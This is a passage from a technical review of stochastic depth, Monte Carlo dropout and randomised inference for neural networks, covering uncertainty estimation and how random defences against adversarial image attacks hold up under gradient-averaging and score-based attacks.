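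Claims of adversarial robustness depend heavily on the strength of the attack used to test them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the image within a set distance of the original. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can seriously overstate robustness, partly because its step size is fixed. The paper introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported. The paper recommends AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new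 defence.

In *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025) chose survival probabilities to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change in its input. For layers applied in sequence, this constant is at most the product of the layers' own constants, so skipping a layer whose constant is above 1 lowers that upper limit. In a network with 12 blocks, their formula gives block l a survival probability of 0.7^(l/12), which falls from 0.97 in the first block to 0.7 in the last.

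The model was a small pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The last column gives the lower of the two accuracies reported for AutoAttack's components.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91.00% | 46.5% | 30.4% | 28.5% |
| Stochastic depth, straight-line rule | 89.27% | 44.5% | 26.0% | 24.1% |
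| Stochastic depth, Lipschitz-guided | 90.88% | 49.2% | 33.1% | 31.1% |

The choice of attacks is sound, but the network trained without noise has suspiciously high accuracy under attack. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked four normally trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same limit on pixel changes. At most 1.8% of the answers stayed correct under PGD, and none did under one of the self-adjusting attacks that AutoAttack uses. The models differ in size and training, but 28.5% accuracy for an ordinary network suggests that Nayal and colleagues' attacks did not work properly. If so, a gain of 2.6 points over that network is weak evidence of robustness.

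The theory does not support the result either. If a layer has Lipschitz constant ℓ and survival probability p, its average factor is pℓ + (1 − p). The paper's derivation swaps the two probabilities, so by its formula, dropping more layers makes the network more sensitive. Even the correct average would describe the random sub-networks used in training, not the fixed network, which runs all 12 blocks. Nayal and colleagues also measured how strongly small input changes affected the output, and the average was slightly higher with their method (0.0119) than without noise (0.0111).

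The paper has other inconsistencies. It gives the last block's survival probability as about 0.90, but its formula produces 0.7, so it is unclear how much noise the network received. It also describes the straight-line rule as more robust, although its table shows the opposite. Finally, it reports a 75% reduction in computation per image, but its formula would skip only about 17% of the blocks on average in training and none in use.

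Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, used hardware errors as training noise. Lowering the voltage of a graphics processor saves power but slows its circuits, so some calculations are slightly wrong. They trained three convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the lowest voltage that still allowed training to finish, then used them at normal voltage, where no such errors occur. Reducing the voltage from 1.031 volts to between 0.806 and 0.837 cut power use by 34% to 39%.

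The faults were tiny, and in a test of repeated multiplication nearly all of them affected the digits that set a number's fine precision rather than its overall size. Running a finished network at low voltage barely changed its accuracy. Omidi and colleagues suggest that the errors still add up over millions of training steps and act as a regulariser, perhaps by steering training towards solutions less sensitive to small changes.

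Omidi and colleagues attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD and gradually raised the limit on pixel changes until accuracy approached zero. The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate at every limit where either kind still gave some correct answers. This was also true when both kinds underwent adversarial training, which uses newly made adversarial inputs at each step. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. They report that training reached full accuracy on unaltered images, but they plot accuracy under attack without giving exact figures.

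This evaluation is too weak to establish the claim. It uses PGD with a fixed step size, which Croce and Hein found unreliable on its own. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist for such tests that calls for using diverse attacks and checking that each has converged. Omidi and colleagues used only one kind of attack.

Chance differences between training runs are also a concern. Omidi and colleagues gave each pair of networks the same starting weights and random seeds, so that only the voltage differed. But Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount made final results vary about as much as changing every source of randomness in training. Hardware faults would therefore lead to a different network even if they had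 no regularising effect. Only repeated runs at each voltage could separate a regularising effect from chance, and Omidi and colleagues do not report any. However, the low-voltage network did better in all six comparisons (three networks under two kinds of training), which would happen only once in 64 attempts if the better network in each pair were a matter of luck.

### Choosing what to skip and drawing it at random

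Once someone has chosen which layers to skip, the shortened network is also fixed, and an attacker can study it as easily as the full one.

When a network's depth depends on the input, identical inputs still take the same route every time unless the rule that chooses the route includes a random step. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) describes language models that stop processing a token once a measure of confidence passes a threshold. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) extends the choice to skipping any layer and running some layers more than once.

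Under random inference the mask changes with every run, and some masks are much worse than others. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* reports a 49.61-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst choices of which 37 blocks to skip, out of 54, in a 110-layer network. A designer who fixes the mask in advance can measure its accuracy first and keep a good one. Random inference has to use whatever mask is drawn, but an attacker cannot know that mask beforehand.

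## Monte Carlo dropout and the uncertainty a single pass cannot show

A fixed network approximates the average output of its sub-networks but doesn't show how much their outputs vary. Two inputs can get the same answer even if the sub-networks' outputs are nearly identical for one and widely spread for the other. Monte Carlo dropout measures this variation by leaving dropout on after training.

### Mean and spread over T passes

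The network runs T times on the same input, with a new mask each time, producing outputs f₁ to f_T. Their mean, f̄, is the prediction. The measure of uncertainty is their variance, (1/T) Σ (f_t − f̄)², or their standard deviation.

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits, and four passes give these probabilities that an image shows a 7:

| Image | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
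|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

A fixed network would give both images a probability of about 0.70. The sub-networks' predictions for A are all similarly uncertain, perhaps because the writing is ambiguous. Their predictions for B differ from one another, perhaps because the training data contained too few digits like it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The spread of the predictions is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the only kind that more training data can reduce.

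The method became popular because it works on any network trained with dropout and needs no retraining. In astronomy, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses it to classify spectra, and *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses it to separate real detections from false ones.

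### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that explain the data well. The network averages the predictions of different settings over the posterior, and these predictions vary most where the data do not determine the answer. Computing the posterior exactly is not feasible for a large network.

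Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that dropout training already approximates this calculation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Variational inference, a standard shortcut, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and makes q as close to the posterior as possible, as measured by the KL divergence.
2. Let q consist of the trained weight matrices with random columns set to zero, where each column survives with probability p. Drawing weights from q is then the same as drawing a dropout mask.
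3. Bringing q close to the posterior means minimising −E_q[ln P(data | weights)] + KL(q ‖ prior). The first term is the expected loss over random masks, and the second is approximately a penalty on squared weights.
4. Dropout training with weight decay minimises the same two terms. The T passes are therefore samples from an approximate posterior.

The argument covers networks of any depth and with any nonlinear function, but it assumes dropout before every layer of weights. The weight decay λ must also match the prior and the noise in the targets through λ = pl²/(2Nτ), where N is the number of training examples, l is a constant of the prior, and 1/τ is the variance of the noise. In regression, the full predictive variance is the variance across the passes plus 1/τ. Even if these conditions hold, q may be a poor match for the posterior, because it can only switch columns of weights on and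 off.

Gal and Ghahramani's best-known example is a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. They rotated an image of a 1 to make 12 versions and passed each through the network 100 times. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For images in the middle, the probability of the winning class could vary across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a user would know to ask a person to label them. But this network had dropout only before its last layer, so it did not meet the argument's condition that dropout be applied before every weight layer.

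They also compared Monte Carlo dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression data sets. Dropout had the highest average log-likelihood on all ten, meaning that it gave the most probability to the correct answers. This score depends on the accuracy of the predictions as well as on how well the spread matches the errors, so it does not measure the quality of the spread alone.

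### Whether the spread falls as data grow

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as examples accumulate, but dropout with a fixed p does not ensure this. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, studied a linear unit that adds up K equal weights, keeps each with probability p, and learns to predict targets with mean ȳ. After training, the variance of its output is

Kp(1 − p)ȳ² / (Kp + 1 − p)².

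With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.050 at p = 0.8 and 0.199 at p = 0.5. It falls as the network gets wider and quadruples if the target values double. The formula does not include the number of examples or the noise in the targets.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula on two data sets of 3,200 targets, one with noise of standard deviation 1 and the other with 10. The variance of the true mean, given n targets with standard deviation σ, is σ²/n, or about 0.0003 and 0.03. At p = 0.8, Monte Carlo dropout gave variances of 0.058 and 0.076, an increase of about a third where the variance of the true mean increases a hundredfold. They attribute the gap between these figures and the predicted 0.050 to sampling, but they used a million passes, which would make the sampling error well under 1%. Slightly unequal weights are a more likely cause, since they always give a higher variance than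 equal weights with the same sum.

According to *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023), Ian Osband objected in 2016 that Monte Carlo dropout estimates risk, not uncertainty. Risk here means randomness that remains however much one learns, as in the toss of a coin known to be fair. By Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, the spread of predictions across passes does not measure risk either.

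*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved a related result for networks of any design. Copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the same weights remain optimal. The dropout masks do not depend on the data, so the spread of predictions stays the same too. Osband and his colleagues admit that the case is "somewhat contrived", but it matters for a system that explores by trial and error, because it has to stop exploring once it has enough data.

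Their proof keeps the weight penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula weakens it as N grows. Weakening the penalty is unlikely to fix the method, because it allows larger weights, which tend to increase the spread.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, question the shape of the spread as well as its size. They fitted a curve with ten weights, a problem simple enough to have a known posterior. Dropping weights at random gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible curves. The method gave the true curve zero probability because it was not among them, but any finite set of models would almost certainly miss the exact curve. A more serious problem is that all 1,024 curves come from one set of trained weights with some set to zero, so the differences between them reflect the masks rather than what the data leave uncertain.

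### Learning the keep probability

Gal and Ghahramani's evidence that the choice of p matters little comes from one comparison on a data set of about 200 points. They trained networks with a smooth nonlinear function, tanh, at p = 0.9 and p = 0.8, and the spreads were almost indistinguishable by the end of training. Gal later treated a fixed p as a flaw in *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), which proposes learning p from the data.

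Gradient descent cannot adjust p directly, because a mask of zeros and ones does not change smoothly with p. Concrete dropout replaces each zero or one with

z = sigmoid((ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(u/(1 − u)))/t),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and t is a small constant. With p = 0.8 and t = 0.1, for example, u = 0.5 gives a z of almost exactly 1 and u = 0.1 gives 0.0003. The factor is therefore nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it has a slope with respect to p.

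The loss also needs a term that pulls p towards 0.5, which ordinary dropout can ignore because its p is constant. The term's weight is proportional to 1/N. Fitting the data pulls p towards 1, so the noise should fade as the number of training examples grows.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 examples, p settled near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, p was between 0.6 and 0.8, and the spread had fallen. This answers the objection that the spread cannot respond to the amount of data, but it does not show that the spread is the right size. Osband and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee how quickly its error shrinks or how large that error is compared with exact Bayesian inference.

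Many users still choose p by trial and error. In the study of astronomical spectra, a grid search gave the highest accuracy for p between 0.82 and 0.92. The most accurate value of p does not necessarily give the best estimate of uncertainty.

### Gaps in the data and unfamiliar inputs

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained networks on 15, 50 or 150 points from a curve, leaving a gap in the middle. They compared Monte Carlo dropout at p = 0.85 with a Bayesian neural network and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions. Both Bayesian models became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of the dropout predictions was roughly the same everywhere.

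Gal and Ghahramani saw the spread grow when a ReLU network predicted atmospheric carbon dioxide far beyond its training period, but with tanh the spread stayed bounded. This may be because ReLU activations can keep growing as an input moves away from the data, so dropping them changes the prediction more, whereas tanh activations level off. If so, a wide spread at a distant input partly reflects large activations rather than a lack of data, and a gap between nearby training points would not produce the same growth.

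When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks trained from different random starting weights, the uncertainty did widen where data were missing. Such a collection is called a deep ensemble when each member is an ordinary fixed network. Its members learn separately and can make different predictions where data are missing, while the sub-networks of one dropout network share their weights. However, an ensemble requires training and storing several networks.

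An influential 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on shifted data. Deep ensembles did best on most measures and were more robust to the shift than Monte Carlo dropout. Later reviews also generally favour ensembles. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes Monte Carlo dropout's estimates as less diverse, and *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls them less well calibrated, mainly because they depend on p. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that Monte Carlo dropout's results also changed with training length and network size, and that it consistently had difficulty detecting unfamiliar inputs.

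However, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, found little difference between ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They generated points from two overlapping classes, which let them calculate the true probability of each class at any position. Both methods were reasonably well calibrated where training points were plentiful. On ordinary test points, the average spread of both methods' predictions stayed level or fell as the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points.

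Both methods failed far from the data. Most training points lay within about 30 units of the centre, but the spread was close to zero at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. Ensembles may have done no better than dropout here because of the classifier's final step, the sigmoid. If three networks give totals of 20, 30 and 40, the sigmoid turns all of them into probabilities of almost exactly 1, and the disagreement disappears. The regression networks of Djupskås and colleagues had no such step. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from their few artificial data sets.

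### Nineteen transformers with dropout switched on

*Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) tested inference with dropout left on in 19 transformers, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The models have about 4 to 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was fine-tuned on 800 examples and tested on 200, split evenly between two yes/no tasks. The "memory" task asks whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage is correct, and the "reasoning" task asks whether a sentence plausibly continues an everyday scene. Each model ran 100 times on every test item, with dropout at p = 0.9.

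The abstract states that "53 percent of models suffer severe accuracy degradation". The results section shows something milder: 10 of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off, by any margin. These five lost the most:

| Model | Accuracy, dropout off | Accuracy, dropout on | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, already trained on question answering | 73.5% | 49.7% | 23.8 |
| ALBERT | 64.0% | 48.9% | 15.1 |
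| DeBERTa-v3, base size | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |
| ELECTRA | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |
| SpanBERT | 74.5% | 70.1% | 4.4 |

The first two fell to the level of guessing. The other five of the ten lost no more than 4.4 points each. Averaged over all 19 models, accuracy fell by only about 1.4 points, so the nine models that did not lose accuracy must have gained almost four points each on average. There is no obvious reason why random damage should help so much, so differences of a few points on 200 items probably mean little.

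Caiado and Hahsler scored each random pass separately and averaged the 100 accuracies. Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the outputs before choosing an answer, so the benchmark also does not measure the method's accuracy in normal use. If 60 of 100 passes answer an item correctly, the item scores 0.6, but the averaged prediction would usually be right. The researchers did not measure calibration, so the results cannot show that the models' uncertainty estimates are poor.

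It is also unclear how much the losses are due to the models never having trained with this noise. Caiado and Hahsler chose p = 0.9 because it is a common default for transformers, but they do not report whether each model had trained with dropout, either originally or during fine-tuning. Dropout also may not always have switched on and off as intended. ALBERT's accuracy varied from run to run with dropout supposedly off, which should be impossible for a fixed network, and GPT-Neo's did not vary at all with dropout on.

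Stronger noise, at p = 0.4, cut average accuracy on the memory task from 79.2% to 53.3% but left the reasoning task at about 49%. Half the answers in each task are "yes", so the models were already guessing on the reasoning task, and their steady accuracy there doesn't support Caiado and Hahsler's conclusion that reasoning is more robust to dropout than memory.

### UAT-LITE

Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use dropout to change how a pretrained transformer processes its input, without retraining it. In the attention step, each token gives every other token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. UAT-LITE adjusts the scores as follows:

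1. It runs the model several times with dropout on, usually between 3 and 10.
2. For each token, it measures how much the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, varies between passes. The average standard deviation of those numbers is the token's uncertainty, U.
3. It multiplies the attention scores by e^(−λU), where λ is a constant. Each pass uses the value of U from the passes before it.
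4. It averages the outputs of all the passes.

In the default version of Hossain and colleagues' method, the U of the attending token shrinks all of that token's scores by the same factor. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give attention shares of 88% and 12%, and halving the scores gives 73% and 27%. An uncertain token therefore spreads its attention more evenly, whether or not the tokens it attends to are stable. This differs from the paper's description of the method as giving less weight to unstable tokens.

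U may also be a weak measure of what the model knows. If dropout is the last operation on the embedding, then at p = 0.9 each number's standard deviation is a third of its size. Hossain and colleagues recognise that U might only reflect the scale of the embeddings, and they test for this.

Expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On three language tasks, UAT-LITE lowered BERT's average calibration error from 0.1072 to 0.0964 and did better than ordinary Monte Carlo dropout. That is a reduction of about 10%, although the figure in the abstract is about 20%. Only one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had a reduction that large, from 0.0816 to 0.0638.

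Temperature scaling did better still on data like the training data. It divides the fixed network's final totals by a single constant, chosen on held-out examples, and needs only one pass. When Hossain and colleagues tested the models on text from different sources, adding UAT-LITE to temperature scaling left the average calibration error about the same. But they found the combination more reliable for deciding when a model should decline to answer, which depends on ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty as well as on the average level of confidence.

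## Random inference as a defence against adversarial inputs

Monte Carlo dropout draws new masks at each inference to measure uncertainty. Because an attacker can't predict which masks the network will use, several groups have also proposed random inference as a defence.

### What a fixed network gives an attacker

White-box attacks such as PGD work well on a fixed network because the gradients are exact and each small step builds on the last. The attacker can also test the finished image on a private copy, and every deployed copy with the same weights will give the same answer.

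Under random inference, each slope of the loss that an attacker computes comes from one randomly drawn sub-network. Suppose four equally likely masks give slopes of 3, 1, −1 and −1 for one pixel. The average is 0.5, so brightening the pixel slightly raises the loss on average, but it lowers the loss under half of the masks. The network's prediction for the finished image is also random, so an image that fools the network in a private test is no longer guaranteed to fool it again, although an attacker who can submit the image repeatedly gets more chances.

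*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* uses game theory to argue for random inference. The attacker tries to raise the loss and the defender tries to lower it, and in such games the best strategy is generally random, as in rock paper scissors. The best random strategy is therefore at least as good as any fixed one, but this doesn't show that dropping units at random is a good strategy.

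### Four random defences

*Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes using different keep probabilities, p, in training and at test time. The designer trains the network with the p that gives the best accuracy, then lowers p at test time in small steps until accuracy falls to the lowest level they will accept. The noise affects only one fully connected layer.

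In each layer, stochastic activation pruning draws activations at random, with replacement, usually as many times as the layer has units. Each draw picks an activation with probability proportional to its size. Activations that are never drawn become zero. If s is an activation's share of the layer's total and r is the number of draws, it survives with probability 1 − (1 − s)^r, and the method divides each survivor by that probability. In a layer with activations 6, 3 and 1, three draws keep them with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%. Large activations nearly always survive, which is why the method can work on a network trained without noise.

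Random self-ensemble adds Gaussian noise to the input of every convolutional layer, both in training and at test time, and averages the outputs of several passes. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, found that about ten passes were enough. Noise in both phases matters because accuracy was about 20% even without an attack when noise was added only at test time, and a network with noise only in training lost accuracy under weaker attacks than one with noise in both.

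Hierarchical random switching randomises the choice of weights instead of disturbing activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, divide a network into blocks and train several versions of each block, with the same structure but different weights. For every input, a switch picks one version of each block, so two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible paths. The blocks are trained in order. The first block's versions are trained separately and then frozen, and the second block's versions are trained while the first block switches at random. The method relies on the observation that networks trained from different starting weights have different weak spots, so an adversarial image has to exploit a weakness that many paths share.

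### The first results

Most of these defences looked strong in their original tests. Liu, Cheng and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small change to the input that makes the network err, and adjusted the attack to account for the noise. At one attack setting, a standard network on CIFAR-10 kept 8.93% accuracy and the noisy network kept 86.06%. At a much stronger setting, the figures were 2.19% and 34.75%.

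Wang and colleagues used the same attack on defensive dropout, but tried to make the network assign each image to a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, with p = 0.7 in training and p = 0.5 at test time, attack success fell from 100% to 13.89% and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, with p = 0.3 in both phases, attack success fell to 43.33% and accuracy was 77%. With activation pruning instead, attack success was 77.78% and accuracy was 76.39%. The pruned network had been trained with a different amount of dropout, but attack success was even higher (85.56%) when pruning was applied to a network trained with p = 0.3.

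Wang and colleagues do not state how many images they attacked. Their C&W success rates on CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 1/90, which would fit ten images, each attacked once for each of the nine wrong classes. If so, the CIFAR-10 comparison is 39 successes against 70, based on only ten images. The MNIST rates would fit 900 attacks, or 100 images.

The choice of attack also makes the defence look stronger than it is. Reaching one particular wrong class is harder than causing any error, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the image was safe. More importantly, the attacker computed each slope from a single random sub-network. On MNIST, dropping one unit in ten from a single layer at test time (p = 0.9) cut attack success from 100% to 24.66%. Dropping so few units barely changes what the network computes, so the noise probably disrupted the search for adversarial images more than it removed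 them.

Similarly, the earlier activation pruning paper found that ordinary dropout at test time added no robustness against an attacker who averaged gradients over random masks.

### Averaging the gradient over the noise

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term gradient masking for defences that keep a model from revealing meaningful gradients. Adversarial images still exist under such a defence, and a better search can find them.

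For random defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described that better search. The attacker wants an image that fools the network on average over its masks. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes:

∇E[loss(f(x; w, m), y)] = E[∇loss(f(x; w, m), y)],

where ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to the pixels. At every step, the attacker therefore draws k masks, computes the slopes for each, and moves the image in the direction of their mean. The method is called expectation over transformation. The four slopes in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 1.66, more than three times their mean of 0.5. For the average of 100 draws it is 0.17, a third of the mean, so the attacker almost always moves the pixel the right way.

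One of the defences Athalye and colleagues tested resizes each photograph at random and pads it with zeros before classifying it. The designers' own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh patterns at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Their attack could change each pixel by at most 0.031 of the brightness range, or about 8/255.

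They also reported 0% accuracy at that limit for activation pruning on CIFAR-10, after averaging ten gradients per step. This result depended on a mistake, which Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The original defence averages its outputs over many passes, but Carlini's reimplementation used only one. To keep accuracy at about 83% with a single pass, he had to double the number of draws in each layer, which weakened the noise.

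Against the correct version, with 100 passes per image, the averaged attack pushed fewer than half of the images into the chosen wrong class, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network, without pruning, succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning in the forward pass but left it out of the backward pass. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

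The conclusion about activation pruning therefore stands, although plain averaging did not establish it. Pruning adds noise around one ordinary network, and that network's exact gradient guided attacks better than a noisy estimate of the defended network's gradient. The original pruning paper had already reported evidence of this. With changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, attacks computed on the pruned network left 76.7% accuracy, but attacks computed on the ordinary network left only 50.8%. An attacker who uses the true defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so the attacks computed on the pruned network were clearly not finding the best changes.

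### The same defences a year later

Siyue Wang and Xiao Wang were lead authors on the defensive dropout paper, and they tested the method again in their 2019 paper on switching. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for PGD without averaging over masks. The last column is an average over several attack strengths.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.17% | 29.18% |
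| Activation pruning | 79.16% | 29.40% |
| Defensive dropout, p = 0.3 | 76.02% | 32.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.04% | 39.92% |
| Switching, 10 versions per block | 78.93% | 61.03% |
| Switching, 30 versions per block | 78.69% | 69.70% |

Defensive dropout lowered accuracy by three points and stopped hardly any more attacks than an undefended model did. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, every attack succeeded against dropout, pruning and Gaussian noise. Averaging ten gradients per step made the attacks only slightly stronger, because PGD already takes 100 steps, each with a new mask, and much of the noise cancels out across them.

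The 2019 experiments are strong evidence against defensive dropout but weaker evidence against Gaussian noise and pruning at full strength. Gaussian noise at the strength Liu, Cheng and colleagues recommend reduced this network's accuracy to about 60%, so the experiments used a tenth of that strength. Pruning acted in only one place, and the pruned network's accuracy of 79.16% suggests that pruning changed very little.

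Switching was much more robust. At 8/255, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time, or 54.5% with the C&W loss. The 2019 paper attributes this to the lack of a central network. Dropout and Gaussian noise are variations on one set of weights, so an attacker can turn off the noise and attack the remaining network, as Dhillon and Carlini did with pruning. Under switching, turning off the randomness leaves one path among hundreds, and attacks on a single path worked less well than attacks on the switching network.

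That robustness depends on having many versions. With two blocks of five versions each, the attack with the C&W loss succeeded 81.2% of the time at 8/255. Adding a third block of five lowered the success rate to 65.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.74% to 74.92%.

The attacks may also have been too weak. They again aimed at a particular wrong class. The paper gives PGD's step size as 0.1, which is more than three times the limit of 8/255 (0.031) if both are on the same scale. Each step would then move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and smaller steps might find more adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defender must resist every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

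### How many samples each side draws

An attacker and a defender can both average over masks. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) worked out how this affects each of them, starting with a classifier whose scores are linear in the pixels.

Let M be the lead of the correct class over a rival, averaged over the masks drawn at inference. Let g be the slope of that lead with respect to the pixels, ‖g‖ its length, and α the angle between the attacker's change and the direction that would reduce the lead fastest. The change has to be longer than

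M / (‖g‖ · cos α)

to make the rival win. With M = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, a change in the best direction needs a length of 0.5. At an angle of 60 degrees it needs a length of 1, and at 90 degrees or more it never succeeds. A random network can thus protect an image by making the attacker aim in slightly the wrong direction.

When the attacker draws more masks, the attack direction varies less, which reduces the angle. The angle doesn't reach zero, because the attacker cannot know which random masks the defender will use. In the experiments, every model's accuracy fell as the attacker drew more samples, and the angle shrank as predicted.

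Averaging more masks makes the defender's prediction vary less, which on its own would make it easier to attack. Däubener and Fischer show that a second effect cancels this one, because averaging also removes the part of the slope that differs between masks and so makes the slope shorter. Suppose the lead falls fastest in direction (2, 1) under one mask and (2, −1) under another, and the attacker moves along (1, 0). For each mask alone, the slope has length 2.24 and the cosine of its angle to the attack is 0.89, so their product is 2. Averaging the two masks gives (2, 0), with a length of 2 and a cosine of 1, and the product is still 2.

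They tested this on CIFAR-10 with two residual networks that keep dropout on at inference. The attacker took a single step, using 100 samples. The keep probabilities below are correct only if the paper's figures are drop rates.

| Network | Passes at inference | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 1 | 92.08% | 42.64% |
| p = 0.7 | 100 | 92.74% | 42.82% |
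| p = 0.4 | 1 | 92.68% | 47.18% |
| p = 0.4 | 100 | 93.69% | 47.02% |

Extra passes slightly improved accuracy on clean inputs but made no difference under attack. The noisier network was about four percentage points more accurate under attack, but the networks had also trained with different levels of dropout, so the noise at inference may not explain the difference.

The number of passes can still matter indirectly. Without averaging, activation pruning needed weaker noise to keep its accuracy, as Carlini's mistake showed. A defender who averages 100 passes can use noisier masks, but needs 100 times the computation. Averaging also had a direct effect in Liu, Cheng and colleagues' tests, where 50 passes were about eight points more accurate than one under weak attacks, but less accurate under very strong ones. They suggest that a strong attack fools most of the sub-networks, so a majority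 decision is wrong more often than a single random pass.

### Noisy answers in black-box attacks

Black-box attackers have no gradients to average, so some use score-based attacks, which rely on the network's confidence scores. The Square attack adds square patches of noise to an image at random and keeps those that narrow the correct class's lead. A small difference between two scores can determine whether a patch is kept, so a little randomness in the network's outputs can make the attack keep or reject the wrong patches.

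*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the randomness at the end of the network. It multiplies all the final totals, known as logits, by one random positive factor, drawn afresh for every query. This changes the confidence but not the order of the classes, so accuracy stays exactly the same. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a factor of 0.5 turns them into 55% and 45%, and a factor of 10 turns them into 98% and 2%. The attacker cannot tell whether a new patch or a new factor moved the score.

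Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image and changes of up to 0.05 of the brightness range. Without a defence, the Square attack succeeded on every image against an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 59.85% of images with factors between 0.5 and 10, and on 43.05% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000. On ImageNet, the wider range reduced the success rate from 100% to 48.52%. Adding light random noise to the input protected the CIFAR-10 network much less, with the attack succeeding on 89.84% of images, and lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

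They then let the attacker send every image k times and average the answers. These tests used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images for k up to 10 and 1,000 for larger k.

| Answers averaged (k) | Factors from 0.5 to 10 | Factors from 0.5 to 1,000 | Light input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% | 56.76% |
| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% | 77.36% |
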